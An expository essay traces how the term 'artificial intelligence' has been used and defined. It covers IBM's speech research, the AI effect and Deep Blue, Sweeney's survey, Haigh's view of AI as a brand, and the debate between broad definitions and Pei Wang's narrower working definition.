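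In the 1970s, ARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM's speech group didn't regard its work as AI. The IBM researchers counted which words tend to follow which in a huge body of text, and used those frequencies, rather than written rules of grammar, to choose between words that sound alike. After "New", "York" is a much better guess than "fork". Most of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, though a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence.

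Some researchers and companies still used the name. Russell and Norvig put "Artificial Intelligence" on the cover of their textbook in 1995. In September 1997 MIT's AI laboratory held a briefing for company strategists. *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, Winston's summary of the briefing, gave "AI is back" as its first message and cited speakers from Microsoft, Netscape, General Electric and Disney. IBM, which had kept the name off its speech research, used it for Watson, the computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The name still helped to promote a laboratory or a public demonstration, but it was less useful to a researcher seeking a grant or a company selling software to a firm that had already paid for a failed expert system.

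### The AI effect

Researchers have complained for decades that people stop calling a technique AI once it works and is understood, a tendency known as the AI effect.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, written around 1960, Minsky suggested that "intelligence" refers to little more than performances that people respect but don't understand. He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a theorem tends to look trivial once someone has really understood the proof.

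In 1971 Donald Michie of Edinburgh printed a blunter version, which he credited to Bertram Raphael. It defined AI as "a collective name for problems" that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport, who reproduces it in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, points out that a problem then stops being AI as soon as somebody solves it. The definition in Rich's 1983 textbook has the same consequence, since it describes AI as the study of making computers do things that people, for the moment, do better.

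Under definitions like these, AI can't have any lasting successes, because a problem stops counting as AI once it is solved. They describe the research frontier rather than the whole field. Michie himself gave a better definition two years later, one that would keep solved problems in the subject. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that the scientific goal was a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. He thought the name "artificial intelligence" was unfortunate, partly because it emphasises artefacts.

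The joke versions are harder to date. Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations, listed them in 2024 for the American Dialect Society. "If it's useful, it isn't AI" appears anonymously in May 1982, and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" appears anonymously that September. In 1999 Eve Phillips, an MIT student, titled her thesis on AI startups *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

People usually attribute the best-known version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", to McCarthy. Three popular books on AI do so, all relying on Moshe Vardi's 2012 editorial in Communications of the ACM, which cites no source in the relevant passage. The earliest attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may have said something similar, though. An August 1992 newsgroup message in Rapaport's collection quotes the line "AI is everything we can't do with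 today's computers" as possibly his.

Computer algebra, in which programs factor polynomials and solve integrals, is a clear example of the effect. O'Toole notes that it was an early goal of AI and became part of the study of algorithms after researchers made great progress.

### IBM says Deep Blue is not AI

The most quoted example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997. In the frequently asked questions on its website for the matches, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence.

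Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, argued that this was wrong. Deep Blue chose most of its moves by a method that AI researchers had developed for chess in the 1950s. The program looks some moves ahead and scores each resulting position, based on things like which pieces remain. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A guarantees a score of at least +1. If the program then finds one reply to move B that leads to −3, it can drop B without looking at any other reply, because B is already worse than A. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, greatly reduces the number of positions the program has to examine, but Deep Blue still examined about 200 million a second.

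Nobody plays chess like that, so IBM's answer makes sense if AI means simulating human thought. Korf replied that the field had always been broader than that, and that chess was one of its oldest problems. He thought IBM regarded the matches as marketing and wanted to avoid a term with a bad reputation. As evidence, he noted that IBM gave some credit to "expert systems" because Deep Blue had a library of opening moves. That library was a plain table of moves with no rules.

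Deep Blue is a weaker example of the AI effect than its fame suggests. Korf complained about IBM's answer before the second match, so IBM had disowned the name "AI" before its machine won a match against Kasparov. That looks more like a company avoiding an unpopular label than people losing interest in a solved problem. Better evidence comes from the days after Kasparov lost, when McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, observed that many people were rushing to assure the public that the machine wasn't intelligent. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

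By then, vision, robotics, machine learning and expert systems all had their own conferences, and many people in them no longer thought of themselves as AI researchers. Korf worried that if each successful area left, AI would be left with only its failures and untested ideas, and would look like a failure however much it had achieved. He didn't think a new name would help, because it would soon pick up the field's reputation.

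### Sweeney's count of 996 works

IBM and Korf disagreed about whether AI means imitating people. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, tried to settle the question by counting what researchers actually did. *That's AI?* (Sweeney, 2003) began with a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook that sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and whether they measure the machine against people or against an ideal standard of correctness. The four resulting kinds of definition describe machines that think like people, act like people, think rationally or act rationally. Russell and Norvig had placed eight textbooks in the grid, two in each box.

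Sweeney shows why the second question matters with a puzzle borrowed from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a certain city 85% of the taxis are brown and 15% are blue. A taxi causes an accident at night, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says it was blue. Out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly call 12 blue taxis blue and mistakenly call 17 brown ones blue, so the chance that the taxi was blue is 12 in 29, or about 41%. Most people say about 80%. A machine built to imitate people should therefore answer 80%, while one built to an ideal standard should answer 41%.

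Sweeney then went through the 1,374 scientific references in the 1995 edition. She set aside 378 that she couldn't find or that belonged to other subjects, such as psychology, and sorted the remaining 996 by the kind of machine each was about. She added a class for robots modelled on animals. A work could belong to several classes, and her totals come out as follows:

| What the work aimed at | Works |
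|---|---|
| Ideal thinking only, mostly logical reasoning | 769 |
| Ideal behaviour only, such as game playing | 192 |
| Both an ideal standard and a model of people | 26 |
| Human behaviour only | 1 |
| Animal behaviour only | 8 |

The first three rows add up to 987 works, or 99%, which is the figure people quote. Only 27 works modelled people. The single work in the fourth row is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chat program, which answered typed remarks by matching keywords. Sweeney did not consider it rational.

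Sweeney also checked ten dictionaries and general reference works, nine of which defined AI by its likeness to people. She concluded that the public expected something different from what researchers were doing, so no one could agree on what counted as progress. For example, researchers would count a better chess program as a success, though it was irrelevant under the dictionaries' definitions. She suggested that researchers might redefine AI to match their work, or that funders might pay for more work on human-like machines.

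Sweeney knew that one textbook's bibliography was a narrow base for this. Only 110 of the 533 references in Patrick Winston's textbook, published three years earlier, also appear in Russell and Norvig's. When she sorted Winston's references too, some classes changed by 10 to 20%, but the overall results were similar. However, Russell and Norvig favoured the ideal standard. Their second edition, also from 2003, defined AI as the study of rational agents, and authors with that view would naturally cite work that fits it.

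Her sorting rule also makes this result more likely. A program counts as ideal if it is designed to get the right answer, and almost every program is. To count as human-like, it has to model how people do the task or reproduce the patterns in what they do. So the 99% figure is probably too high. The weaker finding, that academic AI researchers in the 1990s seldom tried to make programs imitate people, still seems right, since a recount would have to find hundreds more human-like programs to overturn it.

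### Neural networks take the name back

A few researchers, often in psychology or engineering departments, kept working on neural networks while the textbooks left them out. The main difficulty was training a network with several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the network gets most of them right and often gets new ones right too.

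By 1996 the cash-register company NCR was selling machines that used a network of this kind from Bell Labs to read cheques. The people involved usually called this work "machine learning", "pattern recognition" or, later, "deep learning", and few called it AI. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested.

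The turning point was a 2012 image-recognition competition, which a neural network from Hinton's group won by a wide margin. Investment followed, and then the term "AI" came back into use. In a 2021 book, Wooldridge wrote that many machine learning experts would be surprised and possibly irritated to have their work called AI. Haigh remarks in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) that this was already false when Wooldridge's book came out.

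That change was unusual, because computing companies normally give old ideas new names. Here they gave new technology a name from 1955 that had disappointed people for decades. Haigh thinks popular culture explains the choice. "Large language model" sounds technical, whereas everybody knows artificial intelligence from films. Artzi agrees with the historian Stephanie Dick that machine learning got the name more through funding programmes and publicity than by the researchers' choice. These explanations are compatible, since funders and press offices have good reason to prefer words the public knows. Companies raising money benefited from the change, as did researchers who could now apply to AI programmes. Researchers still working on symbolic methods had defended the name when it was out of favour, and found that it now mostly meant something else.

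Michael Jordan has remarked that Wiener's agenda won under McCarthy's name. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the whole passage, in which Jordan also lists operations research and information theory among Wiener's interests and predicts that the situation won't last, because "the pendulum swings more in AI than in most fields". He is broadly right about methods, since today's systems learn statistically from data, as Wiener's followers hoped, while McCarthy bet on logic. The remark is less fair as a judgment of the two men, because McCarthy also bet on writing programs for digital computers instead of building analog feedback devices, and every large neural network today is a program on a digital computer.

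### Chatbots and agents

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. It produces a reply piece by piece, each time taking into account everything written so far. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022.

"Agent" now usually means a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished. The word was already common in AI before this use. In 1995, Russell and Norvig used "agent" for anything that senses and acts, including thermostats, and enthusiasts expected software agents to search computer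 networks for bargains.

By 2025, Haigh wrote, anyone at his university who mentioned artificial intelligence almost certainly meant generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. In Sweeney's survey of a textbook, ELIZA had been the only one of 996 works that did nothing but imitate people, but now most people expected AI to talk like a person. Wooldridge had earlier said that the simple scripted chatbots of the time "are not AI". Researchers increasingly used "artificial general intelligence" for the older goal of matching people across the full range of abilities.

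In June 2024 Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that run AI models, became the most valuable company in the world.

### Whether the AI effect still holds

ChatGPT works, hundreds of millions of people use it, and nobody has stopped calling it AI. O'Toole suspects that the old attitude is obsolete.

The anonymous sayings of 1982 differ on why a technology stops being called AI. Chatbots are useful and still called AI, so usefulness alone doesn't seem to remove the label. The explanation that understanding removes it is more consistent with this, since researchers can describe how they train a model but can't explain in detail how its billions of weights produce a particular answer. Minsky's version, in which people call a performance intelligent while they respect it and don't understand it, fits chatbots well.

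Money explains at least as much as understanding does. In 1997 IBM thought the name "AI" would hurt its chess machine, and today a company that leaves it off a product may lose customers to one that doesn't. Speech recognition is a good test because its principles are well understood and it has been useful for decades. Sweeney wrote in 2003 that virtually all speech recognition projects, once considered AI, now counted as general computer science. Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the term's sharpest critics, includes automatic transcription among the technologies grouped under AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), along with machine translation, face matching and recommendation systems. Understanding can't explain why transcription came to be called AI again, because people understood it at least as well in 2026 as in 2003. The higher commercial value of the name can, although transcription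 programs also changed in the meantime and now mostly use neural networks.

A milder form of the effect persists in conversation. Haigh noticed that when chatbots arrived, other impressive uses of neural networks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, got less attention. People still consider these uses AI, but no longer think of them first when asked for an example.

### Haigh's account of AI as a brand

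Haigh concludes that AI across seventy years is best understood as a brand. A Vienna research institute's summary of his talk *The Brand That Wouldn't Die* describes "a rotating cast of technologies" that have carried the name since 1955 and have little to do with one another or with thinking. He doesn't mean this as an insult. He says every discipline is a brand in some sense, but AI is unusually vague about which methods it covers.

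Haigh compares AI to a brand, which unites products that have little in common, as the AI label united chess programs and speech recognisers. Buyers judge a product by its brand's reputation, so a modest program for stacking blocks looked like a step towards a thinking machine. A brand's reputation can also suffer, as AI's did in the late 1980s, and a brand can outlive all the products it was first attached to. Haigh adds that whether work was called AI depended more on the people, institutions and funders behind it than on its technical content. The two speech recognition groups of the 1970s are good evidence for this.

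It is also odd that the name "artificial intelligence" has survived. Business computing was called "electronic data processing" in the 1950s and "management information systems" from 1959, and each label faded as it aged. Haigh's closest parallel to AI is "the cashless society", which was fashionable in the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2010s. Both phrases describe a future without saying how to reach it, so no particular failure can discredit them.

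Haigh plans to set this out in a book he wrote for MIT Press's Essential Knowledge series, but according to his page on the *AI History Project*, the press no longer wanted books with a strong point of view in that series. Around the start of 2025, he told fellow historians of computing that MIT Press would publish a version of about 50,000 words, with the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. He and his hosts have described the book in notices as still to come.

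The comparison with a brand is imperfect because nobody owns "artificial intelligence" or decides what may carry the name. ARPA, IBM and startup founders each used or dropped the term as suited them, which makes it more like "organic" before governments regulated that word. The brand account also does little to explain why the technologies followed one another as they did. Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel instead describe AI as a living network of ideas that cross-fertilise and change their meaning, according to the university's 2026 announcement of their book *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*. The history of neural networks supports their view, since researchers in the 1980s took up Rosenblatt's idea and fixed the flaw that Minsky and Papert had found in it.

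Haigh partly agrees. He studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s and remembers it as a subfield of computer science with ordinary courses, journals and laboratory exercises. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, a student who signed up for AI could expect to study search, logic and knowledge representation.

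## The case for keeping one broad term

An AI course today may focus on neural networks, chatbots or robots. Defenders of the broad term accept this variety and offer four independent arguments for keeping the term. They argue that intelligence comes in degrees, so any sharp boundary would be arbitrary. They also argue that a loose name helped the field grow, that the public already knows the term, and that other broad terms cause little trouble.

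### Intelligence comes in degrees

Paul Armer, head of computing at the RAND Corporation, proposed around 1960 that people and machines both fall on a continuum of intelligence with many dimensions. His essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* compares intelligence with transport. A bicycle, a lorry and a helicopter differ in speed, load, cost and the ground they can cross, and there is no need to decide which of them can really travel. Likewise, a machine can be far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at following a conversation. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted the essay in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought* and wrote that the programs of the day were still at the low end of Armer's continuum.

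Having many dimensions makes a sharp line harder to draw, because besides picking a cutoff, we must decide how much each dimension counts. That choice can reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose a calculator scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 1 for generality, and a dog scores 2 for speed and 6 for generality. The calculator wins by 10 to 8 if the two qualities count equally, but the dog wins by 14 to 11 if generality counts double. No fact about calculators or dogs determines which weighting is right.

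The Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson gave a definition that suits this view in his *Preface* (2013) to the online edition of his history of the field. He defined AI as the activity of making machines intelligent, and intelligence as whatever enables something to "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". He conceded that AI may lack an agreed definition, but thought that anyone writing its history must have one in mind. His definition counts people, animals and some machines as intelligent, on a scale with "smart cameras" towards the primitive end and people at the other.

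The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford project, adopted Nilsson's definition in its 2016 report. In a passage reprinted in AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), the panel wrote that a pocket calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. They put speech recognition software, animal brains, Go programs, cruise control and thermostats on the same spectrum.

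But a continuum with no natural breaks can still be usefully divided. Doctors count an adult as obese at a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. The formula and the cut-off are conventions, and they misclassify some muscular athletes, but they help doctors compare populations and decide whom to examine. Defenders of the broad term can reply that doctors chose that line for a purpose, whereas people use "AI" for many purposes. That is fair, but it is only an argument against using one line for every purpose.

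The broad definitions also have cut-offs. Nilsson requires foresight, which Watt's governor lacks because it only reacts to errors. The textbook section *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* counts worms, thermostats and countries as agents, but an agent acts intelligently only if, among other things, it adapts to changing environments and goals. The AI100 panel put the calculator on the spectrum but added that such simple devices "bear little resemblance to today's AI".

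Without some threshold, the term "AI" covers some odd things. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Russell and Norvig now describe AI as the study of agents that do the right thing, given an objective. A toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread. Armer's continuum also has room for the toaster, at the very bottom. But Armer's claim is about intelligence, and it doesn't follow that "AI" is a good name for everything that has a little of it, just as we don't call every object hot because it has some temperature.

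### A loose name helped the field to grow

People who defend keeping one broad term tend to quote the same sentence, though they disagree about who wrote it. It says that the lack of a precise, accepted definition "probably has helped the field to grow, blossom ...". *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) credits it to a 1997 essay by Philip Agre, but that essay makes a different point. The sentence comes from AI100's 2016 report, which gives no source for it, though it footnotes Nilsson's definition a few lines later.

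Agre did write about useful vagueness, which may explain the mix-up, but he meant the vagueness of words that researchers use inside the field, such as "planning". In its technical sense, planning means assembling a sequence of steps that leads to a goal. The ordinary word fits almost any purposeful behaviour, so researchers could carry a technique from one subject to another, for example from storytelling to automated design. Agre thought this had a drawback. When he suggested that people don't get through an ordinary day by planning, his colleagues could hardly make sense of the idea, because they already used the word for everything that people do on purpose.

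The AI100 panel gave no evidence for its claim, but the field's history supports it a little. An official definition written in the early 1980s would probably have left out neural networks, as the main textbooks did, and with them most of what people now call AI. In *Is there a definition of AI?*, a reply to a student who had asked a newsgroup for a good definition, Sloman (1989) blamed limited definitions on ignorance of how broad the field was. His first example was people who knew nothing about work on vision, speech or robotics.

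However, neural networks survived and improved for decades without the name "artificial intelligence". The term's looseness later helped AI researchers claim the networks' success, but it is hard to see how it helped produce that success.

Growth is also poor evidence that a name is clear. "Wellness" has become a huge industry, but the word is loosely defined. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how, without a shared idea of intelligence, each research programme picked its own target capabilities, such as reasoning or language use, and then judged progress by its own standard.

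Writing about the word "agent" in 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings argued that if many people are building useful things, it hardly matters that they disagree about terminology (reprinted in Willison 2024). They also warned that a word nobody discusses can turn into a "noise" term. Both points seem to apply to "AI". Engineers who can test whether a program works don't need a definition of AI to improve it, but funders, customers and voters usually can't run that test, so they have to rely much more on the word.

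### People already know the word

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog about language models, defended the term "AI" in January 2024 in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that whenever he mentioned AI, somebody would object that it isn't really intelligent. He agreed that it isn't intelligent in the way people are, and thought "spicy autocomplete" was a good analogy for how many of these systems work. But he didn't think the objection helped people discuss what the systems can do or how to use them responsibly.

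For a year he had mostly written "large language models" instead, and he found himself starting every article by explaining that this was the technology behind ChatGPT. The narrower term was also becoming less accurate, because models had begun to handle images and some people were calling them "large multimodal models". Arguing that a chatbot isn't intelligent also requires defining intelligence, and he expected that debate to distract from the practical discussion.

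Some of the replies Willison published are rather good. Older AI products didn't resemble the machines in films, but a chatbot does at first, so the name encourages people to trust it with decisions it can't make well. One reader, Jim Gardner, pointed out that researchers and people who know only ChatGPT understand the term differently. The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz went further, saying that marketers use "AI" because laypeople misunderstand it, so its main purpose "has become deceptive". Lefkowitz added that much of the deception is unintentional, since a company that insists on more exact words in an industry everyone calls AI faces a long struggle.

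Willison answered the science-fiction problem by telling people that ChatGPT is AI but not AGI, which he thought was beyond dispute. But AGI is harder to define than AI, so it can't do much to clear up confusion about the broader term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a dispute from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

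Two days after his post, Willison apologised for it. In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he wrote that there are many good arguments against the term, that he had decided to go along with the wider culture anyway, and that he had been wrong to imply that others should do the same. This position is more modest and easier to defend. A writer with limited time may reasonably spend it explaining what the systems do.

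Willison had also appealed to the term's long academic history. Screaming At My Screen's blog post *Thoughts on "It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence"* replies that meanings change, so an old use doesn't settle the question either way. Regret about the original choice of name doesn't settle it either. Willison (2023) had earlier quoted the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks a different phrase in the 1950s might have spared us a lot of confusion. Chiang may well be right, but a better name would have been easy to adopt in 1955, while a new one now would have to replace a term that almost everybody uses.

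People can know the term "AI" without agreeing on what it covers. Krafft and colleagues cite a British survey in which 85% of people had heard of AI. Of the 622 who described it, 261 mentioned computers doing things like deciding, learning or thinking, and 155 said it was the same as robots. In their own survey, 80% of AI researchers agreed that automatic number plate readers are an AI technology, whereas an earlier study had found that city government employees didn't see them that way. All of these people could talk about AI for some time before noticing that they meant different things. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as the lack of any "single, well-defined class of objects" to which the term consistently refers.

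That weakens Willison's argument less than it might seem. He needs the word only to introduce a subject, and "AI" works well for this when the rest of the article makes clear that the subject is chatbots. It would not work if he relied on the word alone to tell readers that.

### Other broad words work well enough

The word "medicine" covers many different treatments, but nobody proposes to abolish it. People add a qualifier or use a narrower word when the differences matter. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Wood and colleagues quote, compares AI with electricity, computers and the internal combustion engine, which are general technologies with many applications, and contrasts it with railroads and aeroplanes.

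The best-known comparison comes from critics of the broad term. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without realising that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When rocket engineers make a breakthrough, the news reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask dealers when the new models will arrive.

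A defender of the broad term can accept every detail of this story. The people in it have only one word, whereas we have "vehicle" as well as "bicycle" and "truck", and we get on fine. Likewise, we can say "AI" as well as "chatbot" or "face recognition". The story is a good argument for having and using narrower words, but not for dropping the broad one.

A passage quoted in Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* makes the stronger claim that almost anything one says about vehicles in general will be true of only a small fraction of them. This is an exaggeration, since all vehicles need energy to move, and a heavy one travelling fast is dangerous whatever it runs on. Still, few people would want to read an article limited to such facts, and there are probably fewer that hold for all AI.

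"Vehicle" also has a clear central meaning, which "AI" may lack. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule against vehicles in a park to show that words have a settled core and a doubtful fringe. A car is plainly a vehicle, while roller skates are debatable. The core cases share the purpose of carrying people or things from place to place. The purpose of AI is to do things that require intelligence, but people disagree about what intelligence is. Bender sees no core at all, writing that people apply "AI" to "diverse and unrelated technologies", including systems that calculate the likely shape of a protein.

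The survey by Krafft and colleagues is some evidence that researchers, at least, share a core. The team showed 98 of them six devices in 2019, without giving a definition, and asked whether each was an AI-based technology. These are the shares who agreed at least somewhat:

| Device | Agreed that it is AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automatic number plate reader | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
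| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

The team counted this as broad agreement on everything except the Roomba. That is a little generous, since a quarter of the researchers did not accept the photo software and the binoculars were an easy case. Still, the result suggests that "AI" resembles "vehicle" more than Bender allows. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) argues that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that "AI" is near the extreme among the imprecise terms that laws rely on. The survey is hard to reconcile with that claim for researchers, but it did not test how judges or inspectors would sort the same six devices.

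A more serious difference is that "intelligence" is a compliment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares it with the contested concepts described by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, which rival parties all try to claim in their own favour. Unlike a truck maker, who gains nothing by calling a truck a vehicle, a software company may gain a great deal by calling its product AI. Borderline uses of the term therefore tend to multiply wherever there is money to be made from them.

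Qualifiers help only if they pick out the difference that matters. "Electric vehicle" works in an argument about exhaust fumes because it separates vehicles by what they emit. But Wood and colleagues show that "military AI" covers both weapons that select targets and software that speeds up an army's paperwork. Asking whether military AI is acceptable is therefore hardly more specific than asking whether AI is acceptable.

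### Which uses these arguments defend

The argument from degrees and the argument from familiarity are hard to combine. The argument from degrees uses "AI" for the whole continuum, including cruise control, which few people think of when they hear the term. Used that broadly, "AI" is a technical term whose meaning would surprise most of the public, so the word's familiarity is not a reason to use it that way.

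The case for one broad term supports using "AI" to name a research field, a university department or a newspaper's technology beat. It also supports using the term in conversation, when the setting makes clear which product people mean, and as a heading above more specific terms. In these uses, people don't draw conclusions from the label alone.

Armer's idea that intelligence lies on a continuum does not justify generalizing from one AI system to another. A chatbot's invented court cases are not evidence about a hospital's X-ray software, even if both systems have a place on the continuum. It also doesn't make "Powered by AI" a useful label, because if even a toaster belongs at the bottom of the scale, a buyer learns almost nothing from the phrase. Some critics of the term concede that lawmakers need an umbrella word of some kind, but a lawmaker who accepts that intelligence comes in degrees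 still has to decide how much of it brings a machine under the law.

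## The case for restricting the term to fewer systems

Some researchers want to reserve the term "artificial intelligence" for systems that pass a stricter test, because a definition that includes toasters is not very informative. They disagree about the test. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, requires a system to adapt when it lacks the knowledge and time to solve its problems perfectly. Others require it to learn, or at least to do things that its programmers didn't spell out. The strictest proposal reserves the term for machines with the full range of human intelligence.

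### What a good definition should do

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people already use a word, from working definitions, which propose a way to use it. He thinks a dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, because AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That definition helps a journal editor decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, but AI researchers have built so many different things that it doesn't help anyone decide what to build. For that, a researcher needs a working definition.

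Wang judges working definitions by four criteria, which he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1950 work on probability:

1. Similarity. The definition should stay close to ordinary usage. "Intelligent" must apply to a normal human being and shouldn't apply to a program that sorts a list. It can ignore looser uses, such as advertisements in which "intelligent" just means "better".
2. Exactness. The definition should draw a sharp boundary, without relying on words as unclear as "mind" or "thinking". If intelligence comes in degrees, as Wang believes, the definition should help us work out the degree.
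3. Fruitfulness. The definition should guide research, for example by telling a designer which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore.
4. Simplicity. A simpler concept is easier to use.

These criteria often conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them subjectively. One definition of AI, based on a common reading of Turing's test, is a machine that can pass for a person in a typed conversation. This is simple and fairly exact, but it would exclude any intelligent extraterrestrial that couldn't pass for human. Minsky's account of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems is closer to ordinary usage, but it doesn't specify which problems are hard. If every problem counts, AI becomes another name for computing. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford accepted that result in 1995 and declared all of computer science part of AI. Wang asks why we would then need the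 term "AI" as well.

Pei Wang sorts definitions of AI into five kinds, instead of using Sweeney's four-way grid. The kinds differ in what a machine must share with people, which could be the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the ability to solve particular problems, functions such as learning and planning, or some general principle. He thinks these are separate research goals. Building something that flies and building something that flies like a bird are both sensible projects, but success at the first may be no progress on the second.

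### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang's own definition names a general principle. Intelligence, he writes, is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system doesn't know a procedure that would solve its problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient when it can't afford the time that such a procedure would take. He breaks this down into three requirements, which his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains with some homely examples:

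- The system must be finite and manage its own limits. An ordinary computer fails here, because when its disk is full, a person has to decide what to delete.
- It must work in real time, with tasks arriving at any moment and each having its own deadline. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives you nothing after two seconds and nothing extra after seven.
- It must be open to any task or information that it can take in, even if the information contradicts what it already holds.

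Wang defines adaptation as a system's use of its own past experience to deal with the future. This has to happen within the system's lifetime, so the evolution of a species does not count. A system that sensibly applies last month's lesson still adapts even if the world has changed and the lesson turns out to be wrong, because Wang's definition requires only the attempt.

Wang's reason is a contrast between minds and ordinary programs. An ordinary program needs a well-defined problem, an algorithm that solves it and enough time to run the algorithm. People often have none of these. Somebody looking for a flat in an unfamiliar city can't visit every flat, doesn't know what will come on the market next week, and has to decide by Friday. Wang thinks intelligence means coping with such situations. To him, its opposite is a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers.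 A fixed ability is often better, as in a pocket calculator.

The definition also makes the AI effect look reasonable. Solving a problem for the first time takes intelligence, but afterwards a machine only has to run the solution. *A General Theory of Intelligence* therefore calls the effect fair, although many researchers complain about it. This reasoning fits computer algebra well, but it doesn't explain why automatic transcription regained the AI label after losing it.

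### The replies to Wang

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a special issue of replies to Wang's definition of AI in 2020. The warmest was *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, in which Thórisson (2020) called the definition the most important so far but thought "adaptation" too loose, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He wanted to require that the system can adapt within limits freely set by itself or somebody else, such as having to do the dishes before noon without breaking any. He considered the crucial ability to be writing new programs, which traditional software can't do, and wrote that nobody knew how to make machines do this effectively. Language models now write programs routinely, so his argument now supports including systems that it seemed to exclude.

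Peter Stone, who led the AI100 panel of 2016, agrees that a working definition can help researchers focus, but he doesn't want the whole field to settle on one. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), he prefers a "big tent" in which many working definitions coexist, and he worries that people will use a narrow one to dictate what counts as AI. He points out that Wang's one-line definition needs two and a half pages of explanation, which violates Wang's own demand for exactness. This criticism seems right, because "adapt to its environment" doesn't cover deadlines or contradictory information, which Wang adds only in the explanation. Stone's preferred definition, "a science and a set of computational technologies" inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act, is even less exact, but he only wants it to name a field.

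Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, offered two counterexamples. The "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks anything. A bee, for example, rarely fails to find its way because it uses landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a running record of its own movements. The "Fragile Genius" might be a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. We would call the composer intelligent, and perhaps the bee, though neither adapts much to shortage. Crosby and Shevlin therefore wanted the definition to give some weight to what a system can do.

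Rapaport's reply, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defined intelligence and left out the "artificial". Rapaport proposes "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that asks how much of cognition a computer can carry out. He also disputes the contrast between intelligence and computation. AI programs have always used heuristics, and a heuristic is an exact algorithm for an easier problem whose answer is good enough for the hard one. For example, a driver who must visit twenty towns and return home has about 1.2 quintillion possible round trips, far too many to compare. The rule "always drive to the nearest town you haven't visited" usually gives a tolerable route almost at once, so a completely predetermined rule can cope with a shortage of time.

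Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), replied with *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, which follows McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This definition doesn't mention a shortage of knowledge, so a system with plenty of knowledge could be very intelligent.

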